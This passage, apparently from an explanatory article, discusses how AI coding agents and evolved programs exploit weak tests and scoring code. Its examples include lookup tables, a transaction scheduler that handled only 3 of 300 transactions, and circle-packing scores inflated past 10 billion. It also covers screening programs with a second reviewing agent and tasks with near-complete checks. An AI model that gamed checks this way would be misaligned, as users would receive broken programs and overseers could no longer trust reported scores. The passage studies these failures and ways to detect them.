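Claude Opus 4.6 built Claude's C Compiler under human supervision, separately from the benchmark. The compiler passes the standard suite it was built against, which has more than 900 C programs and checks only that valid programs run correctly. It also handled over 97% of the benchmark's hidden combinations of valid features. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, instead of reporting an error.

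### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. That fits the broad meaning of the term, but the term also suggests cheating, and they found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table when they examined the programs by hand. Mishandled edge cases and features that didn't work together were much more common. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that the SQL failure isn't deliberate, and a hurried programmer could easily write the same database.

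They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If the agents could write the correct code but had no reason to, this should have closed the gap. For the SQL database the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. For the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. So at least some of the gap comes from agents that couldn't build the system, and the visible tests were too easy to reveal it.

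A small gap can also mislead, because a compiler that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

In either case, the user gets a program that passes its tests and doesn't work, but the remedies differ. A lookup table calls for a rule against storing answers, or for tests that the agent can't see. An unfinished database needs a better design, which may require a more capable model. Most of the failing programs SpecBench found seem to be unfinished.

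### Keeping exploits away from the next generation

An exploit does more damage in an evolving population, because a program with an inflated score becomes a parent. For example, the transaction scheduling task in Oved and colleagues' experiments requires a program to put 300 database transactions in an order that finishes quickly. The scoring code checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. One evolved program scheduled 3 of the 300 and scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled them all scored 4,386. In the worst run, the 69 top-scoring programs were all versions of this exploit.

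Such a high score would make most people suspicious, but a less extreme program in the same experiments left out about 45 transactions and scored 4,973, which looks like ordinary progress. Oved and colleagues caught such programs by running them again and counting the transactions. One evolutionary method had appeared to be five times as good as sampling on the task before this check, but was only 2% better after it.

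Vesper looks for exploits during the search. After a program is scored, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that it flags can't become parents. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the second agent flagged 7.8% in one configuration and 16.6% in another. It flagged none when the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini wrote them. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models need more screening, although two models are not much evidence for a trend.

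The screening did not lead to a better final result. Without it, some programs received scores above 10 billion for packing circles, when the true record is about 2.636. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining program matched the best one from a screened search. The cutoff worked because they knew roughly how high a score could be. Screening should be more useful on a task like transaction scheduling, where nobody knows the best possible score, but they didn't test it there. They also don't report how many flagged programs were really exploits, or how many exploits the second agent missed.

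Asking an agent to review its own search is less reliable. In an earlier study included with SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had models speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. In 78.5% of cases, the code ran faster on its own but did not speed up the larger program that used it. When the model had to check for exploits after each improvement, the figure fell to 59.1%. On programming-contest problems, the same review raised the figure from 44.1% to 64.8%. Some of these cases may not be exploits, since speeding up a minor part of a program often makes no measurable difference to the whole.

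### Tasks with a nearly complete check

Some tasks make it much harder for a wrong program to pass. Oved and colleagues tested circle packing and the Heilbronn problem with scoring code that checks the positions of the circles or points directly. They examined the best program from each of 120 runs on each task and found no exploits. The absurd circle-packing scores in Vesper don't contradict this, because Vesper's agents worked in a folder that also contained the scoring code, which may have given them a way around the check.

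Formal proofs are the clearest case, because a proof checker verifies every step and leaves no untested inputs. A reader can trust a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, without reading it, as long as they trust the checker and confirm that the statement it checked is Fermat's: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. That statement takes one line however long the proof is, whereas the rules of the C language fill hundreds of pages, and the tests for Claude's C Compiler missed a whole class of them.

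Rebuilding the source code of an old video game is another task with a strong check, because the result can be compared with the original game. In the strictest version of the check, the computer compiles the rebuilt code and compares the output with the original byte by byte. If they match, the rebuilt game behaves exactly like the original on every input and has any bugs the original had. The comparison doesn't show whether a person could understand the rebuilt code.

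Someone who wants new accounting software has no original program to compare it with, and a full description of what it should do would run to many pages.
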